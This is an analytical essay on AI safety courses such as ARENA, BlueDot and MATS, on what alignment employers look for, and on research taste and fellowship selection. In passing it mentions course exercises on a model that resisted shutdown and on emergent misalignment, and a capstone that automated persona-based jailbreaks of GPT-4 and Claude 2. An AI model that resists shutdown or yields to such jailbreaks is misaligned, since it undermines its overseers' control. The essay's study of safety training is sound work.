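Much of what ARENA teaches is ordinary machine learning, and the reinforcement learning week would be just as useful to someone who wanted to make models more capable. ARENA acknowledges this and addresses it through admissions. It selects mainly for technical skill, especially in Python, and for how likely applicants are to go into AI safety instead of general AI development. It also advertises mainly where people already know about AI safety. ARENA is therefore an alignment course partly because of who attends it.

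### What changed between 2023 and 2026

ARENA's second round lasted six weeks in the early summer of 2023. O'Rourke and McDougall list the days for each taught chapter in the organisers' review of the round, and ARENA's call for applicants that year gives the length of the capstone.

| Chapter | 2023 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 5 days | 5 days, optional |
| Transformers and mechanistic interpretability | 8 days | 5 days |
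| Reinforcement learning | 7 days | 5 days |
| Training at scale | 4 days | dropped |
| Evaluations | none | 5 days |
| Capstone | 6 days | 5 days |

The "Training at scale" chapter taught participants how to spread the training of a large model over many processors. They rated it poorly, and the organisers decided to move its essential parts into other chapters. The share of taught days spent on interpretability and the accompanying transformer material fell from a third to a quarter, so by this measure the course has become more balanced.

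ARENA's material has grown much faster than the time available to teach it. In February 2026 its founder, Callum McDougall, announced eight more sets of exercises in *New ARENA material*, each taking a day or two. Three are on interpretability, and the other five form a new chapter called "alignment science", which is mostly about how and why models misbehave. In one set, participants study models that began to misbehave much more widely after being trained on something narrow and harmful. In another, they look at a model that resisted being switched off and test whether it was misaligned or just bad at the task. The eight sets would take 8 to 16 days, but the week meant to cover most of them has only five. In the summer of 2026, some participants got only about halfway through that week's material, so the list of topics overstates what any one person learns.

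Three of the five alignment science sets come directly from Anthropic's alignment blog. Using them keeps the course current in a field where methods go out of date within months. It also means that people who may later apply to work at Anthropic practise on the company's recent projects. This is a fairly concrete case of the shared training that DiMaggio and Powell thought would make organisations alike, although the chapter also uses work from elsewhere, such as the shutdown experiment by the non-profit Palisade Research.

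ARENA's organisers have also changed their stated goals. In 2023, one of the three goals was to help participants form their own views about competing research agendas. O'Rourke and McDougall admitted that the reading groups for this were not well organised, and that success was hard to measure because there was no correct belief to test for. ARENA now judges itself on how well it finds strong participants, teaches them machine-learning skills, integrates them into the existing AI safety community, and speeds up their move into the field. Talks and conversations may well still help participants think independently, but independent thinking is no longer one of the criteria.

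### Working through one exercise

ARENA's sample exercise for applicants replicates a well-known piece of interpretability research. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied which parts of the smallest version of GPT-2 are responsible for how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

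McDougall built the exercise from TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a document of text and runnable code by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Participants begin by checking that the model can do the task. The model scores every possible next word, and participants subtract the wrong name's score from the right name's. Nanda uses four sentences in two versions each, with the names' roles swapped, so that any general bias toward a common name cancels out. The average gap is about 3.55, which makes the right name more than 30 times as likely as the wrong one.

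They then look for the parts of the model that produce this gap. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's. The final score is very nearly the sum of the parts' contributions, so participants can work out each head's share. Only a handful of the 144 heads matter much, and a couple of those push the score towards the wrong name.

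This shows which heads write the answer but not where they got the information. To find that out, participants run the model on an altered sentence in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John" and the gap between "Mary" and "John" flips to −3.55. They run the altered sentence again, but this time they replace one piece of the model's internal activity with the same piece from the original run. This is called activation patching. They measure how far the answer moves back:

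recovery = (patched gap − altered gap) ÷ (original gap − altered gap)

A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original answer. A patch that brought the gap from −3.55 up to 0 would score 3.55 ÷ 7.10, or 0.5. Participants repeat this for every layer and every word to map where the information that matters is. In the early layers it is at the second "John", and around layers 7 and 8 it moves to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction.

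The explanation has three steps. Some attention heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others move this information to the end of the sentence and reduce attention to "John", and a last group copies the remaining name. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that take part.

Participants succeed at the activation patching exercise by reproducing the expected plot. *The IOI circuit & activation patching*, an anonymous study guide to the exercise, lists which heads should come out strongly positive and which strongly negative. A mistake in the code soon shows up as a wrong plot. The model is tiny by current standards, so the experiments need little computing power, and Nanda describes seeing results very soon after having an idea as one of the pleasures of this kind of research. Problems like this suit a course that spends a week on each subject.

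The original research was less tidy, and it showed that an explanation can reproduce a behaviour very well and still leave out much of what the model does. The 26 heads alone reproduced 87% of the gap, but when Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that copy the name, the gap fell by only 5% because other heads took over. A simpler version of the circuit without these backups matched the model about as well on the basic test. The team also searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently, and found some that made the two differ by as much as 3.09, compared with an original gap of 3.56.

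Nanda says openly that he cut corners on rigour to keep the notebook moving quickly, and ARENA's fuller version goes on to rebuild the circuit. The more serious limit is that somebody else chose the question. Wang and colleagues picked this task partly because a simple procedure solves it, and finding such a task was a substantial part of their achievement. Participants practise answering a well-chosen question but get much less practice at choosing one, which is a large part of what researchers mean by research taste.

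### Capstones

This could change in the capstone, since participants choose the project. For people who liked the names exercise, ARENA suggests, for example, using the same method on another behaviour or improving the method itself. Either would be a sensible project for a week, but participants could complete it without asking whether this kind of explanation would help with a dangerous model. ARENA strongly encourages participants to replicate a paper related to the course but will support other projects if they are small enough.

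O'Rourke and McDougall describe four capstones from 2023 that particularly impressed them. One group looked inside a maze-solving network that had learned the wrong goal. Another traced how information moves through a language model, and a third searched a model's internal activity for signs of whether a statement was true. The fourth automated a method of bypassing chatbots' safeguards by having them play a character, and produced harmful answers from GPT-4 and Claude 2. Three of the four involve looking inside a network, but these are the organisers' favourites, so they don't show what most people chose.

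The organisers also said they would like to assess future capstones on depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clear and replicable reporting, and good engineering. These are sensible criteria for a one-week project. They don't include the importance of the question, though a good supervisor would presumably raise it.

Capstone week also covers careers. In the summer of 2026, participants heard talks from the MATS fellowship and Apollo Research, both of which select people like them. A capstone can therefore also serve as a first signal to an employer, but few participants seem to think of it mainly that way. ARENA asked the 29 people in its January 2026 round for the most valuable thing they had gained. Staff sorted the answers into 46 items, only two of which were an impressive capstone.

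### Courses with other contents

Several courses include the names exercise. OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* (ARBOx) was a two-week course in summer 2025 for people new to interpretability. Participants built GPT-2 from scratch, replicated one or two papers (the names study was the suggested example), and had a brief introduction to reinforcement learning. Some of the material came from ARENA. The Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, teaches the same 26 heads in a university course. A University of Chicago course on language models gives 8 of its 18 lectures to interpretability and 5 to alignment.

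BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks, and requires no programming. For each unit, participants read and write for two or three hours, then discuss the material online for two more with about eight others and an expert. The course aims to give them an overview of the field so they can work out where their skills would be most useful. Those who want to produce something can apply for a separate project sprint afterwards.

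| Approach | ARENA (autumn 2026) | ARBOx (2025) | BlueDot Impact | University of Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | programming, most of a week | programming, main subject | reading and discussion | 8 lectures |
| Training on human preferences | programming | brief introduction | reading and discussion | not listed |
| Evaluations | programming, one week | not listed | reading and discussion | not listed |
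| AI control | optional introduction | not listed | reading and discussion | not listed |
| Scalable oversight | not listed | not listed | reading and discussion | 1 lecture |
| Agent foundations | not listed | not listed | not listed | not listed |

Scalable oversight is the part of oversight research that looks for ways to judge work too difficult for people to check unaided. BlueDot Impact's course covers the most approaches but in the least depth, while the two bootcamps cover fewer in more depth. Agent foundations is missing from all four lists. A likely reason is that three of these courses are about how language models work and how to experiment on them, and agent foundations mostly isn't. The need for checkable answers is a less likely reason, since mathematics has plenty of checkable exercises.

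MAIA, a student group at MIT, runs the course that focuses most on concepts. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group with no work between meetings. After an introduction to machine learning and a session on forecasts, participants spend one unit on how developers can specify the wrong goal and another on how a model can acquire a goal that nobody specified. The course also covers policy. In a later unit, MAIA expects participants to be able to make the best case both for and against relying on interpretability to catch a deceptive model, and it recommends a critique of nearly every argument that interpretability is useful. Someone who took only this course would know why people doubt interpretability but couldn't do any interpretability work, while someone who took only ARBOx might well be able to do the work without knowing why people doubt it.

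A few programmes aim to support less popular work. In 2026, AIAF ran an eight-week paid fellowship on what it called neglected approaches, for people who had already thought hard about alignment. The fellowship had six places, while an ARENA round takes about 30 people.

### Why the designers teach it this way

O'Rourke and McDougall's main defence is that most people trying to enter the field lacked practical engineering experience. University courses lagged behind, and some participants' undergraduate degrees had never covered the transformer, the design behind every major language model. A bootcamp could fix that in weeks, but it could not also teach people to weigh research agendas against one another, which takes years.

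ARENA expects applicants to already have a solid idea of how they might contribute to technical AI safety, and says it isn't an entry-level programme. Some later programmes teach strategy explicitly. In the first of LASR Labs' 13 weeks, participants compare agendas and practise judging which projects are promising, then they spend the other twelve on a paper. This division of labour is reasonable for people who go through all the stages, but it works less well for someone who studies ARENA's files alone and then applies straight for jobs.

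The designers also explained that interpretability took up so much of the early course because it gives quick feedback, has many open problems, and lets newcomers start without much background or computing power. In *How ARENA course material gets made*, McDougall similarly says that a good set of exercises covers an active area of research, teaches both theory and programming, runs on modest hardware and ends with a satisfying result. McDougall left out one influential method partly because few people were still working on it and partly because it took a lot of careful work for little reward.

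These are good reasons for choosing exercises, but a course that covers areas because they are active helps keep them active when its graduates go on to work in them. O'Rourke and McDougall wrote in 2023 that interpretability was popular with new researchers partly because courses like theirs had produced so much teaching material on it, and that the course "could be a lot more balanced". They planned to add scalable oversight and adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs designed to make it fail.

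Three years later they have partly succeeded. Evaluations, AI control and the alignment science chapter have widened the course considerably. But in summer 2026, scalable oversight was still among the topics participants most often asked for, along with red teaming, the deliberate search for ways to make a model misbehave. One participant wondered whether the course should cut back on interpretability now that industry's priorities had shifted.

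The same participants' comments on the evaluations week suggest why balance is difficult. They found its exercises less polished, got less immediate feedback, and wanted to know what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one. There is no published answer to check a new evaluation against. One of the 26 named the week as the best part of the course, while nine named interpretability. They thought they could have learned the evaluations material alone in 1.3 weeks, compared with 2.4 for interpretability. Designers who follow the feedback forms will tend to teach more topics whose exercises have right answers.

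McDougall's newer exercises are also meant to teach some judgement. Since AI agents can now write much of the code, McDougall suggests that people let them help and save their own effort for the exercises that seem worthwhile. In one of these, participants work out why a steering experiment failed. A syllabus of such exercises would prepare people for research much better than you would guess from a list of its techniques.

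### What participants report

Most evidence about the effects of these courses comes from surveys by the people who run them. Because ARENA surveys everyone on the last day, all 26 people who finished the summer 2026 round answered, as did all 29 in January. On average, the summer group rated their competence in interpretability at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 6.4 afterwards. For evaluations, the ratings were 3.7 and 7.3. They estimated that learning everything alone would have taken nearly ten weeks. Self-ratings are weak evidence of skill, but participants very likely learn something, since they spend five weeks on exercises that involve building things that work.

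At the end of ARENA's summer round, six of the 26 participants had full-time jobs in AI safety waiting for them. ARENA presents this as part of an exceptional result, but all six had their offers before the course started. Another six were partway through applying for a particular job, two of them as a result of being at ARENA. Eight more were applying generally, five planned to, and one was heading for a related field. In January, four of the 29 participants were in a hiring process, one of them as a result of the course. The direct effect on hiring that ARENA can demonstrate by the last day is therefore three applications from 55 people. The full effect is probably larger, since jobs can take months to come through and some people do fellowships first.

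Admission makes the outcomes even harder to interpret. The summer round had 571 applications for about 30 places. Twelve of the 26 had or were working towards a doctorate, and eight already had experience in AI safety. People like this would often have done well anyway. BlueDot Impact has trained over 10,000 people since 2022 and puts the number now working on "making AI go well" in the hundreds, or between 1% and 10%. That share may understate the courses' effect, because many of the rest may never have wanted to change careers. BlueDot Impact also selects further during its courses, by identifying promising participants and introducing them to employers and fellowships.

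An outside survey would help. Harvard runs the same evaluation for all its courses, including Boaz Barak's on AI alignment and safety in autumn 2025. Of the 65 students, 44 (68%) responded, and they rated the course 4.43 out of 5 overall, against a department average of 3.99. The response rate was lower than ARENA's, but the result is more informative because it can be compared with the department average. The evaluation still measures only whether students liked the course.

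Course materials and final projects can't show what people go on to research. Eighteen of the 26 summer participants said that their career goals had shifted at least partly, but ARENA doesn't report in which direction. Some of the influence may come from outside the classroom. ARENA shares a building with Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact and several fellowships, and participants repeatedly said that they learned most about the wider field over lunch and dinner. One valued "orienting myself to what people seem to think is important". These conversations could narrow participants' interests more than any exercise, or broaden them, depending on who takes part. In 2023, several participants left more interested in governance after six weeks of almost entirely technical training, which surprised the organisers.

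## What do employers say they look for?

Even people who take a broad course still have to get hired. The fullest accounts of what employers want come from two rounds of interviews by MATS, which trains people for many of the employers it interviewed. Job advertisements offer a partial check on these accounts, because companies write them for a different purpose.

### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

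In the winter and spring of 2024, yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people for MATS, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. The team was checking a common claim that AI safety was mainly short of research leaders, and found it only partly true. Some mid-sized organisations did want more leaders, but they often needed good managers more than people with original ideas.

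The team sorted researchers into three loose types. Iterators run many experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next experiment. The main example is Ethan Perez, who mentors fellows at Anthropic. Connectors link theory to experiment and choose what to study based on their own understanding of the problem. Examples include Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are best at managing people and projects or explaining the work to others. Experienced researchers often fit more than one type.

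| Type of employer | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with under 10 staff | Iterators | machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10–30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Interviewees gave practical reasons for these priorities. The companies had a long backlog of experiments and needed people who could find their way around a very large codebase. Small organisations usually existed to pursue one founder's idea, so they had little use for someone with a different one. At around 20 staff, they began to need managers. University researchers also mainly wanted Iterators, but they valued Connectors more than the companies did, partly because they treat the design behind today's language models as one of several worth studying.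 Funders set the priorities for independent research, and they preferred proposals within established directions.

When asked whether one organisation could use another person with big ideas, an interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good, because plenty of people already had bad ones. Most organisations would make an exception for a Connector with a strong record, but that is little help to newcomers, who don't have a record yet.

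Employers most wanted Iterators, who were also the easiest type to recognise. yams and colleagues suggest comparing two postdoctoral researchers by how many papers or code contributions of similar quality they have produced, or comparing two people with the same programming-test score by who finished first. Most interviewees knew of no more reliable way to identify a promising Connector than weeks of conversation with several experts. The backlog of experiments gave employers a real reason to hire Iterators, but some of the preference may exist because Iterators' ability is easier to check.

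In response to these answers, MATS decided to weight its intake towards Iterators, avoid selecting against Amplifiers, and give Connectors time and good company without judging them on early output. Employers' needs in one spring therefore influenced whom the largest fellowship meant to admit in later years. The interviewees did not agree about what the field would need in future.

### Who was asked, and about what

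All 31 interviewees were anonymous, and yams and colleagues reported a "distilled consensus" without saying how many people held each view. They also considered only the existing job market, where they saw few openings for theoretical work unconnected to current AI systems, so there were few employers who could have argued for hiring people who do that work.

One reader of the study compared asking existing organisations how many Connectors they needed to asking a company how many chief executives it wanted. This is a serious limitation of the study, because an organisation founded on one research agenda will naturally ask for people to carry it out, and nobody can interview the organisations that a new Connector would have founded. A member of the MATS team replied that they had deliberately said little about the staff new organisations would need.

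Another reader pointed out that the hundredth person working on interpretability probably adds less than the first. The MATS team member answered that many interviewees had asked for roughly 50 Iterators, ten Amplifiers and one or two Connectors, and that each agenda could absorb more than a hundred Iterators if it had enough managers. But the team member also thought that five Iterators, an Amplifier and a Connector would achieve more in interpretability than 30 Iterators. Both answers could be right, but readers could easily miss the second because the table puts Iterators first in three of its four rows.

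A member of Anthropic's interpretability team disputed the ranking for companies. That team considered managers its most important vacancy and had found them hard to hire. The commenter also thought the study undervalued research engineers, without whom the team could not have produced *Scaling Monosemanticity*, its 2024 paper on finding features inside a full-sized commercial model. MATS replied that research engineers are a kind of Iterator, and that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so a fellowship should still train fewer managers. This reply addresses how many people of each type to train, but yams and colleagues had presented their table as an order of priority, and someone using it to choose a career could easily conclude that management mattered less.

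Ryan Kidd, who oversaw the study, has since put more emphasis on management. In *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, a January 2026 post by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he listed research managers, founders, communicators and executives who have run a team of 30 or more among the hardest people to find. People who want to reduce AI risks mostly want to do the research themselves. Kidd thought that someone could manage research very well without being a great researcher.

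### Why a reference outweighs a paper

MATS held its second round of interviews in the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, from companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies. He wrote up the overall impression without counting how many people gave each answer.

Technical organisations said that their main constraint was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, and more money doesn't change that. Organisations therefore try to hire people who need very little supervision, and they are afraid of hiring the wrong person. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, followed by the opinion of a colleague whose standards they know. Both count for more than credentials, interviews or even publications.

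It is sensible for employers to rely on the word of trusted researchers who have worked with a candidate. Someone who shared an office with the candidate for three months knows whether the ideas were theirs and whether they needed help every day, which an employer can't learn from a paper with six authors. Academic references are a poor substitute because, as one interviewee complained, every professor calls their students brilliant. But while people can write papers alone at home, they can work alongside a trusted researcher only if that researcher or a fellowship chooses them first.

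Some large organisations had enough supervisors but could not get approval for more posts. The leading AI companies split safety work into two tracks. Researchers test new ideas, and a separate group builds the successful ones into products. That group must reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Companies mostly fill these product posts with their own engineers, because outsiders can't practise the work. Fellowships therefore lead mainly to the research track.

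Teichman's account is less independent than it looks. MATS chose the interviewees from its own knowledge of the field, and one of its conclusions was that fellowships play a crucial part in hiring. The published versions of both studies also end with an appeal for donations to MATS. The two rounds involved different people and produced no counts, so comparing them can't show how much demand has changed.

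The companies' actions support the main finding, though. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined its staff, after the company had watched them work for four months. An employer that trusted direct observation would behave this way, but that doesn't prove that references outweigh papers, since Anthropic may also have picked strong people to begin with.

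### What the advertisements ask for

Anthropic wants applicants for its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* post, open in March 2026, to have significant engineering experience, some experience of experimental AI research and some familiarity with AI safety. Having written papers is a bonus. Anthropic also wants people who prefer fast-moving group projects to long solo ones, which is close to a definition of an Iterator. Five of the six sample projects involve building tools or running experiments, and the sixth is contributing ideas, figures and writing to papers and talks.

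OpenAI divides its alignment research among several posts, including *Researcher, Alignment*, *Researcher, Alignment Science*, *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* and *Researcher, Misalignment Research*. Both companies also advertise fellowships, which have different requirements.

| Position | Skills | Methods and tasks named | Qualifications and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment researcher | engineering; experimental AI research | scalable oversight, AI control, debate between models, jailbreak tests | bachelor's degree or equivalent experience; interviews in Python |
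| Anthropic, safety fellow | fluent Python; quick implementation; clear communication | scalable oversight, AI control, mechanistic interpretability, model organisms | no doctorate or papers needed; references, technical tests, interviews, research discussion |
| OpenAI, alignment researchers | hands-on work with large models | evaluations, monitoring, training models to confess faults, automated red teaming | doctorate or equivalent experience for the general post |
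| OpenAI, safety fellow | research ability, technical judgement, execution | a paper, benchmark or dataset by the end | no particular credentials; reference contacts |

"Model organisms" are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, so that they can study how the misbehaviour arises and what removes it.

Several of these methods appear in ARENA or BlueDot Impact courses, so someone who has taken one of those courses will at least recognise the vocabulary. Formal qualifications matter less than in most research jobs. Anthropic says that candidates for its research post need no educational credentials, although a standard paragraph further down the listing requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations* post is also open to people who have never worked on safety, provided they can take charge of an ill-defined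 project and see it through.

The advertisements match the interviews on the skills employers want, but much less on the evidence they want of those skills. Anthropic and OpenAI both ask would-be fellows for references, but Anthropic's advertisement for the full-time research post doesn't mention them. People inside the field would know to spend the next six months working with someone Anthropic's staff trust, but an outsider who read only that advertisement would reasonably spend them practising engineering or writing a paper.

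Job advertisements include only what a company will say in public, and they don't show how much each item counts. Two companies also can't represent the whole market, since small non-profits and universities described somewhat different needs in 2024. But the companies do want some Amplifiers. OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Alignment* post calls for at least four years of managing research or technical programmes, and the duties include tracking who in the field is working on what.

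### What happens when AI runs the experiments

In the 2025 interviews, employers still preferred Iterators but doubted this would last. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments. Organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. Some company teams said AI had already completely changed how they worked.

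Experienced engineers also got more out of AI tools than junior ones. They noticed when the generated code was badly designed and told the AI what to fix, while juniors tended to accept it and ended up with tangled code that somebody later had to rewrite. Automation can therefore raise the standard for a first job even while it makes each task easier.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how much of an Iterator's job AI agents can do. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery of users and obedience to jailbreaks, and for each one, gave agents a small open model that showed it. An agent reads the literature, proposes a training method, trains the model for about 30 minutes, and sends the result to a separate program for scoring. Five agents work on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours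 and share their results.

The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined the test scores using a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower total than an ordinary average would. A method that closes 0.8 of the gap on one test and 0.2 on another scores √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.4, rather than 0.5. A method that closes none of the gap on one test scores zero overall.

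For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. At the study's rates, running five agents for 6.4 hours would cost about $130 in model fees, excluding the cost of training the models, while one researcher's eight hours would cost up to $1,200.

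The contest favoured the agents, because they could learn from one attempt and try again, while the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Even so, proposing, testing and improving methods is a fair description of what employers hired Iterators to do, and agents that can make 150 attempts in two days are good at it.

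In a second comparison, 30 further runs in which the agents began from a human researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which they chose their own direction. Expert guidance about method seems to add little once the problem and its tests are fixed. But people had chosen the ten failures and the tests that defined success, and Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that such tests only stand in for real-world misbehaviour. Deciding what to measure is closer to what employers expect from Connectors.

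It is not yet clear that jobs for Connectors will follow. When a reader asked whether such forecasts could be trusted, Teichman answered that the companies really wanted a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with exceptional taste, and suggested checking again in two years. Late in 2026, Anthropic was still telling prospective fellows that it cared much more about their ability to "execute on research" than about their credentials. Iterators usually develop judgement by running many experiments, so if agents run most of them, it is hard to see where junior researchers will get the practice that employers want.

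### Is research taste a skill or a matter of agreement?

Employers in the second round named research taste as perhaps the most important ability and the hardest to develop. They meant spotting promising directions, choosing a project of the right size, and setting priorities without constant advice. Programmes have started to test for it. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a test that MATS used in choosing fellows for its summer 2026 cohort. Applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction, and about 394 of the roughly 600 who had reached that stage took the test.

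A test is fair only if good judges roughly agree about the answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how closely such judges agree. An AI model wrote 135 proposals for experimental safety research, modelled on real ones from Anthropic's fellows. Ten researchers from MATS and Constellation, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them judged each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

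Before discussion, two researchers who compared the same two proposals preferred the same one 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Discussion alone didn't help. Afterwards, researchers agreed with people outside their pair 49% of the time overall, and this rose to 68% only when a researcher had discussed the proposals and also felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues kept the confident judgements in which one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other, and limited how often any proposal could appear. For the 92 pairs of proposals that remained, they estimate that other researchers would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time.

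The best AI model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and none of the others did clearly better than chance. The others included Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models of the time on general tests of AI agents. Some of the disagreement with the labels arose because the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. On pairs of proposals written for different questions, Fable 5 matched the labels 69% of the time.

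The 77% applies only to pairs that Baig and colleagues had selected for being clear. In a discussion of *TASTE* on LessWrong, a reader objected that the people had discussed the proposals and the models had not. One of the researchers accepted that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of people who have had a discussion. The schedule gave people only about six minutes to read and score each proposal and another four to discuss it.

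Taste does not seem to be purely a skill in the way that reading an X-ray is. If it were, trained people should mostly agree, and their disagreements should come from mistakes. In recordings of the discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because somebody had misread the proposal, and 9% because somebody didn't know about earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, feasibility and novelty. Later results may show who had the better expectations, but are much less likely to settle how much novelty is worth.

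All ten judges came from two closely connected institutions in the same field, yet they barely agreed with one another. These data therefore also count against the opposite view, that taste just means agreeing with insiders, because there was hardly an insider opinion to agree with, at least about proposals that one AI system had written in much the same style. People would probably agree more about proposals that varied more in quality, as the judges did when the scores were far apart.

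Research taste seems to be a real skill, but its results usually arrive too late for a hiring decision. Employers who can't wait for them have to ask whether a candidate's judgement seems good to people they already trust, so the assessment partly reflects whether those people agree with the candidate. Much then depends on who happens to read the candidate's proposal. An interviewer may reject an unusual idea because it is bad or because they have different expectations about future AI systems, and the candidate will rarely find out which.

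*TasteVal* (2026) instead has experts and AI systems carry out research tasks. At least two of 24 experts attempt each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant, and the best human attempt becomes the standard. This tests people's judgement against experimental results rather than a colleague's opinion. The method suits questions that an experiment can answer within the time limit, so it leaves out many of the questions that employers hope Connectors will ask.

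### Experienced people who try to enter

Employers say they lack managers and mid-career staff, yet such people report great difficulty getting hired. In interviews, eighteen professionals with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law, government and consulting described their attempts. One went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Another was advised to show initiative by building something, but couldn't find anyone who knew what sort of project would count. Nine of the candidates didn't know which signals mattered.

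The same interviewers spoke to seven people who led organisations or recruited for them. Five interviewees with experience of hiring described questions about values that mainly tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended and whether they used the right vocabulary. These signals are much harder to acquire for a civil servant with two children than for someone who lives in Berkeley. One public-health specialist, who had spent most of a 20-year career in government, heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI work. An employer who believes this may never test the belief, as in Spence's model.

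Some evidence also supports the employers. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and recruiters met candidates who couldn't discuss the experience on their CVs. Another organisation found that people with impressive backgrounds in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Most of the 18 professionals also came forward after an earlier article about problems with hiring in the field, so they probably had more trouble than average. Many of the jobs they described were in management, operations or product work, so their accounts are better evidence about the shortage of Amplifiers than about who gets to do alignment research.

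### What employers would change

The employers Teichman interviewed wanted better ways to see people at work, but they disagreed about how long a trial should last. Some thought a three-month fellowship was too short to separate independent researchers from those who do well under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials with no expectation of finished research, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates.

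The length of a trial affects which abilities employers would see. Four weeks would favour people who run experiments quickly. Longer observation is fairer to people who are rethinking a question, but it leaves fewer places. Short trials would help outsiders more, because they could earn a reference without first winning a fellowship, although people with jobs or families may struggle to take a month away.

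Employers also proposed that every fellow leave the programme with a standard assessment containing the mentor's ratings of taste, speed, communication and independence. This would make references easier to compare, but employers could rely on it only if they knew the mentor's standards, so it would mostly help people already inside the system. Mentors would also have a reason to be generous once their ratings decided who got jobs, as professors do now. Ratings of taste would need particular care because the judges in *TASTE* agreed so little when they worked alone. If two mentors scored a fellow separately and then compared their reasons, they would at least see how much of the rating was one person's opinion.

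Employers also wanted training programmes to give fellows practice on large shared codebases, which would prepare them for work that companies now give to their own engineers. They wanted researchers to know more about the whole field, including which dangers are plausible, which agendas address them and what each agenda assumes. ARENA tried to teach something similar in 2023 and found it hard to measure. An employer who wants this knowledge now would have to reward it at interview, perhaps by asking candidates to make the best case against their own project.

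## Which applicants does a large fellowship choose, and do its signals predict good research?

MATS scores its applicants on a common scale, much as employers would like fellowships to score their graduates. Mentors later rate the fellows they supervise. Comparing the scores with the ratings can show whether the applicants who scored highest became the fellows their mentors rated highest.

The data come from MATS (2026), a set of 31 short analyses dated May 10, 2026, which cover five cohorts and recommend changes for the next one. The analyses are unsigned and are published on a separate website from the fellowship's. The official site's *Summer 2026* page confirms that the cohort had 120 fellows, 100 mentors and a multi-stage admissions process, but doesn't mention the analyses. They are probably genuine, since they use application scores and mentors' ratings that an outsider couldn't easily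 get.

An AI probably did much of the work. The technical notes refer to a file called CLAUDE.md, where programmers usually put instructions for Anthropic's coding agent. This could explain why several of the written summaries contradict the tables beside them. In those cases the tables are more reliable, because the summaries are only interpretations of them.

### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

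Applicants for summer 2026 went through three stages. In the first, they described their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks, such as empirical research (mostly experiments on AI models), theory or policy. A language model screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. In the second stage, language models graded the remaining applications against a rubric. In the third, people who had done well enough applied to streams, each a group of places under one mentor or team. The mentor or team reviewed the stream's applicants, tested or interviewed some, and ranked those they wanted.

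MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers.

| Point reached | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 36% |
| Tested, interviewed or ranked by a stream | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 9% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 6% |

The other 63 people whom mentors ranked went on a waiting list. The AI-graded second stage removed 1,187 people, more than half of all applicants and nearly twice as many as the mentors then passed over. The rubric's criteria therefore matter a great deal, which is new. In the seventh and eighth cohorts, each stream reviewed its own applicants, according to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*. The ninth added some central review, and the tenth, in summer 2026, was the first to rely on it fully. An applicant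 with an unusual background now usually has to satisfy a general rubric first, whereas finding one sympathetic mentor used to be enough.

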